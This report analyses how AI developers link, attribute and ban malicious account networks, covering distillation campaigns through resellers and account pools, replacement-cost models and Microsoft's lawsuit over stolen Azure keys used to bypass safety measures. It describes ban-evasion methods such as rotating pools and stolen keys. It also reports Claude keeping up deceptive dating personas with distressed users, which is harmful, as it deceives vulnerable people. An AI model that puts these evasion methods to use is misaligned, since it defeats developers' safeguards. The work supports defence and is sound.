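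Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of accounts with the same operator and 10 million pairs with different operators. A VPN exit is shared by 60% of the same-operator pairs and 3% of the different-operator pairs. The template is shared by 50% of the same-operator pairs and 0.01% of the different-operator pairs.

| Pairs that the investigator is considering | Same operator | Different operators | Chance of same operator |
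|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Pairs with the same VPN exit | 600 | 300,000 | 0.2% |
| Pairs with the same exit and template, if the clues are independent | 300 | 30 | 91% |
| Pairs with the same exit and template, if everyone with the template uses that exit | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

A shared VPN exit is weak evidence by itself. Only 3% of unrelated account pairs share one, but unrelated pairs outnumber pairs run by the same operator by 500 to 1.

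The 91% figure assumes that the clues are independent both among pairs of accounts with the same operator and among pairs with different operators. In each group, pairs that share the template must be no more likely than the rest to share a VPN exit. This fails if both clues have a common source, such as a training manual that includes the template and tells readers which VPN to use. Everyone who had the template would then use the same exit, so finding the exit would add no evidence, and the probability from the template alone would be 33%. Customers of one reseller could cause a similar problem by using the same addresses and software.

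A tip can improve the starting odds by narrowing the search. With starting odds of 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10,000, the same VPN exit would raise the probability to about 17%. But if the other company had picked out the accounts because of that exit, the investigator must not count it again as evidence that they are linked.

### Merging strangers and missing accounts

Investigators can wrongly merge unrelated operators into one network or miss part of a real one. Twitter merged two operations when it investigated the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts around the 2016 US election. In January 2018, Twitter (2018) linked 3,841 accounts to the agency. It later found that 228 of them probably belonged to a different operation, based in Venezuela, and removed them from its public data in February 2019. The Moscow Times reported that the confusion arose partly because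 both groups had used the same fairly obscure phone provider to create accounts. Twitter later concluded that a commercial entity had probably run Venezuelan accounts that it had first associated with the agency.

The 228 accounts made up only 6% of the list, but they posted so much that the agency's output seemed to surge in 2017 to far above its level during the election campaign. A Senate committee displayed the apparent surge at a hearing and Bloomberg published an analysis of it, but it disappeared after the correction.

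Twitter also wrongly flagged some ordinary users. Vice's *Twitter re-activated an account* describes one, @RobbyDelaware, whose account appeared on a congressional committee's published list of suspected Russian trolls. Twitter admitted the mistake and restored the account.

When investigators attribute unrelated people's accounts to one operator, they overstate the size of the network. They also record false returns, because a newcomer who resembles a banned operator looks like that operator coming back. If they fail to link some of an operator's accounts, they understate the network's size and may undercount or overcount returns. A developer that doesn't connect a new account with a banned operator will record a new operation instead of a return. But if it bans 10 of an operator's 15 accounts and discovers the other 5 a month later, it may record a return even though the operator never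 left.

OpenAI's count of more than 40 disrupted networks would be too high if it had split one operator's accounts into two networks, and too low if it had merged two operators' accounts into one. Developers cannot avoid both errors simply by changing how much evidence they require, because stricter standards leave more of a real network running and looser ones lead to more bans of innocent people.

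### What outsiders can check

Readers of a threat report can't see the accounts or the logs, and the developer that selects the cases may have a stake in their subject. OpenAI, which depends on large data centres, reported in June 2026 on Chinese accounts that were campaigning against such centres. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, E&E News expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and other supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate.

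The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reports that independent researchers found the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. Experts quoted in WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* doubted that China was funding the protests and thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions. These views are compatible with OpenAI's findings, since OpenAI saw no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts. But only OpenAI has the records that would show whether it grouped the ChatGPT accounts correctly.

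Stated confidence levels are hard to check for the same reason. Anthropic has high confidence that the two groups in GTG-14022 share an operator, but low confidence that a person who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor. Readers can see which conclusion Anthropic considers safer, but not how often its high-confidence conclusions are right.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. It did not publish the number of accounts, the evidence that linked them, or any indicators of compromise (technical traces that other defenders could search for).

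Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no actionable intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported harsher reactions from a security specialist called djnn, who found little in the report that anyone could verify, and from Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it attributed the attack and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution, but added that the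 attribution was not necessarily wrong.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the missing reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fit the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to be inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein had further evidence but could not disclose all of it. Office hours are weak evidence, because many people keep them and an impostor could imitate them. The overlapping infrastructure might be much stronger evidence, but Klein did not describe it.

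Suspected Chinese state users appear in so many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases that choosing an American model is hardly evidence against a Chinese origin. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model when they had private ones, and suggested that they might have wanted the attention.

Klein said Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. Some secrecy is justified because operators adapt to what they read. Nimmo and colleagues found scammers asking ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes after people online had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing. An operator who learned that a VPN exit had exposed an account network could switch to another exit. Logs may also contain private information about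 victims. The drawback is that Anthropic's partners can test its evidence, but the public doesn't learn their conclusions.

In October 2025, Volexity reported on the phishing group that OpenAI also investigated. The Stack contrasts this report, which included indicators, with Anthropic's. Volexity inferred from the group's nonsensical decisions, the pace of its work and the variety of its campaigns that it was using a language model, but conceded that no single piece of evidence could prove this. OpenAI found the ChatGPT accounts, including the one with the phishing email address, and some of the users' code resembled malware that Volexity had described. OpenAI knew of Volexity's findings, so the two investigations were not fully independent, but each company had evidence that the other lacked, and their evidence was consistent.

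Outside reporting has also supported other cases. Anthropic linked a platform for profiling users in Iran and the Gulf to the company S2T. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T surveillance product after finding a brochure for it in leaked Colombian military files. The advertised abilities closely matched what Anthropic saw on Claude three years later. Microsoft separately reported in July 2026 on a method of attacking hotel guests that Anthropic attributes to Russian spies. After the Chinese official described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, OpenAI found that Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023.

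Outside research can also correct a developer's assessment. OpenAI based its impact rating for a Russian campaign called "Stop News" partly on the campaign's apparent partnerships with British websites. It lowered the rating after other researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited flaws in the sites to add their own content.

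Journalists and security firms can best check what an operation does in public. They cannot see who logs in to Claude or ChatGPT, so they can seldom confirm how many accounts an operator had. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives them more to check than its report on GTG-1002. For the French advertising agency's fake news network, Anthropic lists sample websites and a technical identifier that they share. But its indicators for GTG-14022 describe the operator, the targets and the format of the briefings. Another developer could use these to look for similar activity, though a reader can't use them to test whether the two groups of accounts shared infrastructure.

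## Resellers and pools of accounts: evidence from large campaigns

A reseller sends requests from many unrelated customers through the same account and may spread one customer's requests over thousands of accounts. Investigators usually treat everything on one account as the work of one operator, which can be a mistake when a reseller is involved. Most of the largest account networks in the threat reports belong to resellers or to companies that used resellers.

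### How a reseller works

A reseller's customer pays the reseller instead of the AI developer and sends prompts to the reseller's service. The reseller's software forwards each prompt to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini through an account in its pool, then passes the answer back. The developer sees the pool account's sign-up details, payment method and network address, all of which come from the reseller. It also sees the prompt, which may identify the customer. But it has no record of the customer's name, country or bank card, and it can't tell from the account alone whether two prompts came from the same person.

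The reseller's software can usually send any request to any account. Programs that use a model generally resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so one account can continue a conversation that another began. If the developer bans one account in a pool of 1,000, the software uses the other 999, and the customer may not notice.

Some pools also have several routes to the same model. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes systems that switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. The routes include the developer's own API, cloud companies that host its models, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection. The agencies also describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations",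 which hide where requests come from.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) found resellers advertising discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscription prices. They can charge so little partly because they don't pay full price. Some collect free trial credits on large numbers of fake accounts, and some use stolen keys. Others exploit credits meant for start-ups, which can reach $100,000 from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google. One reseller accidentally exposed data showing that it had nearly 900 active users.

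Resellers can automate sign-ups. Kirk counted over 105,000 attempts in one month to register with an AI video company that offered free trials. The attempts came from only 251 network addresses, about 420 per address, and Kirk doesn't say how many succeeded. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of fraud and so benefits if customers consider it a serious problem.

Some customers may not know that they are breaking the developer's rules, since resellers often have professional-looking websites. They may also not know that some resellers save and sell their conversations. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such transcripts to train its own models. SenseTime didn't need Claude accounts to obtain them, so Anthropic had no SenseTime account to ban for this.

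### Anthropic's distillation cases

AI companies routinely distill their own models, training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Illicit distillation also takes a great many answers, and a Chinese company can't openly buy them from Anthropic, so these campaigns use large pools of accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

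The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000. If many were, the total better reflects the resellers' stock of accounts than the number the three companies held themselves. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so each handled thousands of exchanges on average.

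Anthropic had high confidence in all three attributions, and its evidence helps explain how an investigator can identify the customer behind a reseller. Requests carry metadata, which is information other than the text of the prompt. In Moonshot's case, some of this metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and in DeepSeek's case it led to individual researchers. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same operators on their services.

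These leads may not last. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that operators now remove identifying information from requests.

In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by the same three companies and by Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The volumes were much larger. Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported in February, and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. Better detection may account for part of the increase, but the measures Anthropic took in February hadn't kept these companies out.

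ASIS International describes a congressional investigation that found Chinese users and firms kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries even after American AI developers strengthened their controls.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also acted as hidden intermediaries between their own customers and Claude. Moonshot forwarded some requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One user, who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. This user had no Claude account that Anthropic could ban and was not trying to evade a ban. Their request passed through Moonshot and then through a network of fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

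MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that the reseller exists to collect exchanges for training. The choice of models fits this explanation, but a reseller might also choose them because people in China can't easily buy them elsewhere.

### Alibaba's second pool

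Anthropic describes Alibaba's campaign as the largest distillation attack it has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and sent their traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

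An operator with a second pool ready can keep operating after losing every account in the first. The ban still removed nearly 5,000 accounts, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the interruption lasted or how much traffic fell afterwards. It also doesn't give the date of the ban, so we can't compare daily volumes before and after.

An earlier disclosure gives different figures. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic told two American senators in a letter of 10 June that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted exchanges in the same way both times, at least 122 million of the later total came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Either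 Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed.

The account figures are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in the letter, but in September it described a first pool of nearly 5,000 and a peak day with more than 3,500. The letter may have counted every account used over 45 days, including replacements for banned ones. If about 3,500 were active at any time, an average account would have lasted roughly a week. This is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

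Adding up the account totals for different companies could count some accounts more than once, because some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### How the accused companies and others responded

NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reported that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment about the June letter when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who thought Anthropic's allegations were intended to hold back Chinese technology.

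The Chinese government has replied more fully. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the American agencies' allegations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Now財經台's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* reports that, after Anthropic's September report, the Foreign Ministry said it firmly opposed distortions of fact and smears against China.

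Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique. It objects to fake accounts and unauthorised use, and the ministries' replies, as reported, don't address the fake accounts.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that outside researchers saw a lack of evidence for American claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. But a company can collect millions of answers from Claude and still owe most of its progress to its own work. Anthropic's records are good evidence of the traffic, but much weaker evidence of how much it improved the Chinese models.

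The American agencies support Anthropic's account to some extent. They name five of the seven companies that Anthropic named in September, leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and add a sixth, StepFun, but the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own records. Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest, since it competes with these companies and has asked Congress to penalise them.

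### How much traffic each account carried

The average number of exchanges per account gives a rough idea of how easily a developer could have spotted each account. The table uses Anthropic's September figures.

| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its peak day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in 10 days | About 280 |
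| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | About 6 |

An Alibaba account with 860 exchanges spread evenly over a day would have had one every 100 seconds. Nobody could keep this up by hand, but a programmer whose coding agent makes a request at every step can produce hundreds in a working day. An AI developer would therefore do better to look for accounts that are active around the clock than for high daily counts. According to Help Net Security, the American agencies' warning signs include continuous use without idle periods and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage.

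Zhipu's 273 accounts averaged about 2,800 exchanges each in ten days, counting only those in which it used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period. If they all went through the same accounts, the average would be about 11,000 per account, or 1,100 a day. Zhipu had the fewest accounts in the table but may have had the most exchanges per account.

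At the other extreme, Moonshot's accounts averaged only 56 relayed requests each over ten days, or about six a day. A rule that flagged accounts at that level would also flag most regular users, so Anthropic could hardly have found this pool by looking for heavy use.

The content of the relayed requests would not have helped much either, because Moonshot's customers had written them as real questions. Alibaba, by contrast, inserted the same prompt into every request. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this prompt let Anthropic attribute the traffic to a single coordinated effort. To find a pool like Moonshot's, a developer has to look at what the accounts have in common, such as their registration details, payment methods and when they became active.

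A pattern across accounts can be obvious even when each account looks ordinary. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but the prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

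The averages don't show how traffic was divided among the accounts. Some may have carried most of it while others were held in reserve. The Moonshot figure also leaves out other activity on those accounts. Anthropic attributed an average of 250,000 exchanges a day to Moonshot between May and July, more than eight times the rate of the relayed requests, and the reseller may also have had other customers.

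A small campaign may not need a pool. Lawfare mentions that Google reported a distillation attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. At the rate of Alibaba's accounts on the peak day, one account could send that many in about four months, and 120 accounts could do it in a day. The number of accounts therefore depends on the size of the job, how quickly the operator wants the answers, and how much attention each account can safely attract.

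### A dating-app studio and a dozen strangers

Pools of accounts also have uses other than distillation. GTG-15001 is a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas played by Claude talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio mixed the personas with real people, about one for every three personas, whom it paid to make video calls and do other things Claude couldn't, so that users would believe the apps were genuine. Once users had used up their allowance, they had to buy in-app coins to keep talking.

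The studio relied on Chinese resellers to obtain Claude accounts and rotate between them. Anthropic describes a "fleet of throwaway organizations" and accounts that employees held directly, but gives no number for either. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or 169,000 a day. The studio could have sent that many with about 200 accounts if each was as active as Alibaba's, or with about 30,000 if each was only as active as those that relayed traffic from Moonshot's customers.

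The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, even when users disclosed serious illness or distress. It was easier to recognise the accounts as fake than to recognise the conversations as fraud. Anthropic says its general measures against fake accounts often catch accounts from these Chinese resellers. These measures can close an account without revealing what its users were doing.

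The studio also used other companies' models, a small one to suggest replies for the paid workers and another to produce images. Banning the Claude accounts would not have affected these parts of the business, so Anthropic told those companies what it had found.

In another case, Anthropic began with a single account that someone had used to draft a grant application for research on pox viruses. The account turned out to belong to a reseller and to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The customer with the grant application had used it for about an hour. An investigator who assumed that one person was behind the account's whole history would have attributed the other customers' activity to the virologist.

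The account was created with a randomly generated email address shortly before its first use. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to relay computers that a banned account farm (an operation that creates accounts in bulk) had also used. This suggests that whoever ran the farm had opened new accounts, but shared relays, like shared VPN exits, don't prove it.

If Anthropic closes an account like this, a dozen customers lose access until the reseller moves them to another account. The virologist would not have to register again or find a new way to hide their location, since the reseller does both. One platform that served virologists regained access within days of a ban.

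### Hackers with their own pools

Some hacking groups build pools of accounts themselves. In May 2026, Google described two groups linked to China. One of them, UNC6201, tried to use a publicly available program that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The program supposedly gets past the tests meant to keep out bots and completes the text-message check. Google believes a steady supply of such accounts helps hackers protect their work from bans and get premium access without paying.

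The second group, UNC5673, mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia. It used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models and lets several people share the cost. If Google bans the group's accounts, the hackers can still send the same requests through their Anthropic or OpenAI accounts.

Google describes methods more than results. It reports that UNC6201 tried to use the registration program but does not report that the attempt worked, and it gives no account totals for either group. The software is weak evidence of bad intentions, because honest programmers also like to reach several companies' models through one connection. Google suggests that developers find these pools by analysing the network infrastructure behind them.

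The American agencies found that Chinese AI companies also spread their requests over several developers. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models and DeepSeek of using versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, as well as xAI's Grok. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about such campaigns, although Anthropic believes American competition law makes this harder.

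### What it costs to replace banned accounts

A simple model gives the cost of keeping a pool at the same size:

daily replacement cost = number of accounts × price per account ÷ average lifetime in days

Suppose a reseller keeps 1,000 accounts running, and each lasts ten days and costs $2 to set up, including the email address, phone number, payment card and any subscription. The reseller loses 100 accounts a day and pays $200 a day to replace them. If the developer learns to find the accounts twice as fast, they last five days and the replacement cost doubles to $400 a day. These figures are invented, but halving how long accounts last doubles the replacement cost at any price.

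The importance of the extra cost depends on who pays it. If the reseller in this example has 900 customers who each pay $10 a month, it takes in about $300 a day. After paying to replace accounts, it makes $100 a day if they last ten days and loses $100 a day if they last five. A large technology company could ignore the same increase. At these invented prices, keeping 3,500 accounts running would cost $700 a day if each lasted ten days and $7,000 a day if each lasted one.

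Developers can also raise the price of an account. Anthropic may now require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. In February it tightened the checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the programmes that operators most often exploited. If such checks raised the price of a working account from $2 to $50, the reseller with 1,000 accounts would pay $5,000 a day instead of $200. However, honest customers must pass the same checks.

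According to SecurityBrief US, a September 2026 Google report found that average prices for stolen AI accounts on underground markets had more than doubled during the year. That would double the cost of replacing accounts for a reseller that relies on stolen ones. But demand had also risen sharply, so the higher prices don't necessarily mean that bans had made accounts scarcer.

The model also helps explain why operators send so many requests through each account. The replacement cost per request is the price of an account divided by the number of requests it handles before the developer closes it. A $2 account that handles 860 requests a day for ten days costs about 0.02 cents per request. An account that handles six a day over the same ten days costs more than 3 cents per request, and would have to last nearly four years to match the first account's cost per request. Spreading traffic thinly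 makes a pool harder to detect, but it is expensive unless the accounts are almost free. This is another reason to suspect that Moonshot's 5,380 accounts carried more than the relayed requests.

One weakness of the model is that it assumes accounts are banned steadily, a few at a time. If the developer closes all 1,000 accounts on the same day, the reseller must pay $2,000 at once to replace them, and its customers have no service until it has rebuilt the pool. The interruption may hurt the reseller more than the expense, since customers can leave. A second pool prevents the interruption, but the reseller has to pay for accounts that it may not need yet.

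### Why Anthropic attributes pools to an organisation

Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious activity to a specific organisation instead of banning resellers' accounts one by one, because attribution lets it act more comprehensively. Banning accounts one at a time gives the operator time to replace each one. It may also help the operator learn how accounts are detected, for example if those with one type of email address disappear while others survive. When Anthropic knows which company is behind the traffic, it can look for the company's other pools and for accounts that employees opened themselves, and close them together.

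If a developer delays banning accounts while it investigates, the operator can keep using them. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says this gave it an unprecedented view of the whole process. It doesn't say whether it let the campaign continue to learn more, or how many exchanges MiniMax collected after Anthropic first noticed the campaign.

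Attribution works best when one organisation uses most of a pool. It is less useful against a reseller with a dozen unrelated customers, none of whom controls the accounts. Even if a developer correctly attributes a campaign to Alibaba, the reseller that supplied Alibaba may keep selling to DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The developer has to act against the reseller too, and may need help from the companies that host the reseller's computers.

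According to Help Net Security, the American agencies advise developers to send suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them, and to alter the answers in confirmed cases. An operator who doesn't know an account has been caught has no reason to replace it. But the agencies also found that Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. And a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal.

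Other defences apply to every account, so they don't depend on finding the pool. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. When Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, the model's safeguards degraded the results so much that Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

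## Stolen keys and hijacked accounts: evidence from intrusions and a lawsuit

The accounts in a reseller's pool were often opened for the purpose. Some operators instead take over a real customer's access with a stolen API key or session token (the data that keeps a user logged in). Anyone who copies one of these can generally use the account without its password.

Banning an account whose key was stolen would shut out the thief, but also the customer who pays for the account and whose own products may depend on the model. A developer does better to revoke the key and warn the customer. The thief then loses only that key, and a thief who has used only stolen keys has no account of their own for the developer to ban.

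According to Anthropic, a thief can resell stolen keys, use them at the owner's expense, and make the thief's activity look like the owner's. Because the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's, the developer may struggle to tell them apart. Attempts to break into a website, for example, could come from a security company testing a client's defences. The owner knows what its software should be sending, but is more likely to check the bill than individual requests.

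If a thief runs up $100 of usage in a month on the key of a hobbyist who normally spends $20, the bill will be six times its usual size and the hobbyist will probably investigate. The same $100 would add only 1% to the bill of a company that normally spends $10,000, which the company could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most detailed public record of this kind of theft comes from a lawsuit over Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images, and then learned through an investigation that the keys were stolen. The culprits made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

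Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group's members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted and supplied it, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. Users typed prompts into a simple page, and the group's software sent them to Azure with a stolen key. Users therefore needed neither an Azure account nor programming skill.

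Slides hosted by NCSL, the association of American state legislatures, list 379 compromised keys. Microsoft replaced the keys and notified the customers. Far more than 379 people may have been using them. One informant told Microsoft's lawyers that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, though the informant was accusing other people at the time and may have exaggerated.

Microsoft sued three people, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who had used stolen access to get into its systems but did not seem to have made anything that broke its content rules. A filter for prohibited images would therefore have had nothing to flag.

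Microsoft alleges that the group ran its scheme from at least July to September 2024 and would have continued if Microsoft had not invalidated and replaced the customers' keys. The last specific date in the complaint for this period is 17 September, about seven weeks after the discovery. The complaint doesn't explain the delay. Investigators may have needed that long to find hundreds of keys, or the group may have kept acquiring new ones. It is also unclear when the thefts began. Microsoft keeps prompts for at most 30 days, so by late July it may already have lost the records of earlier misuse.

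### The seizure and the group's reaction

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft had already dealt with the keys described in the complaint and was now pursuing the group's infrastructure and members.

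The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft could then redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators. The company also obtained expedited discovery, which lets a party demand evidence earlier than usual, and had evidence preserved at places that hosted the group's systems. Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, wrote that Microsoft hoped to learn who was behind the operation and how they made money from it.

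By 27 February, Microsoft had identified several members and named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It alleges that Yadegarnia controlled the image software's source code and held stolen keys, that Krysiak and Tấn had relays and stolen credentials, and that Yuen adapted the relay to work with Google's cloud. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois for a similar reason, but kept the right to sue again.

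Within weeks of the seizure, members of the group speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers, blaming one another. Microsoft cites this reaction as evidence that legal action disrupts and deters such groups.

The quarrel is good evidence that members feared being identified, but not that they stopped. In the amended complaint, Microsoft predicted that they would probably resume their attacks if they got more keys. It also alleged that the wider scheme had continued until at least January 2025, months after the last specific date it gave for the misuse in 2024. This end date is not very firm, because the filing has the word "DATE" after "January 2025", apparently left over from a draft. Yuen's version for Google's cloud came with apparently stolen Google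 credentials, which Microsoft could not revoke.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the company's major operations up to June 2026, credits the Storm-2139 lawsuit with cutting off the group's revenue but mentions no arrest or other criminal outcome, and no judgment or damages. For other lawsuits, it reports that arrests in Nigeria came three months after one seizure and that an Egyptian court jailed members of another group 15 months after Microsoft acted against them. Microsoft would probably have mentioned an arrest in the Storm-2139 case if it had known of one.

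### What a court adds to a ban

A ban works only on the developer's own service, but a court can give a company control of a website hosted by someone else and order third parties to keep evidence or hand it over. According to slides on the NCSL site, the seizure produced additional evidence, and the slides list the identification of the developers beside it. A court can also forbid a person to misuse a service through any account or key, and a defendant who disobeys risks punishment.

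Microsoft also asked for money, including, under one claim, either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Collecting that from a defendant in Iran would be very difficult. To argue that the court had authority over people abroad, Microsoft's lawyers pointed out that the organisations that run the .org and .net address systems, which the group's websites relied on, are based in Virginia.

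A lawsuit is also slow. Microsoft first filed nearly five months after its discovery, whereas a developer can revoke a key as soon as it knows about the theft. Suing made sense against a service with a website and many customers, but it would rarely be worth the expense against one person using one key.

Court papers can also be more precise than a company's public statements. Microsoft wrote in its blog posts that the group had taken exposed keys from public sources, but conceded in the complaint that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all of them. American courts can penalise lawyers for unsupported factual claims, which may explain the extra caution. Unlike many threat reports, the complaint also gives dates for the misuse, states where some victims were based, and separates users who made harmful images from those who apparently didn't.

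The complaint is still one side's account, but the defendants can dispute it before a judge. An operator described in a threat report has no comparable opportunity. If the defendants never appear in court, though, the evidence may go untested.

### Hacking with the victims' own keys

The thieves in the Azure case wanted to generate images, but several operators in Anthropic's September 2026 report used stolen keys to break into other organisations. Anthropic stresses that thieves took these keys from its customers' systems and did not compromise its own.

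GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist wrote software that searched public software packages for keys their owners had left in them, checked which keys worked, and rotated requests among them. This mixed the activist's traffic with that of the legitimate owners and meant that no single owner had to pay for the whole campaign, although Anthropic doesn't say how many keys there were.

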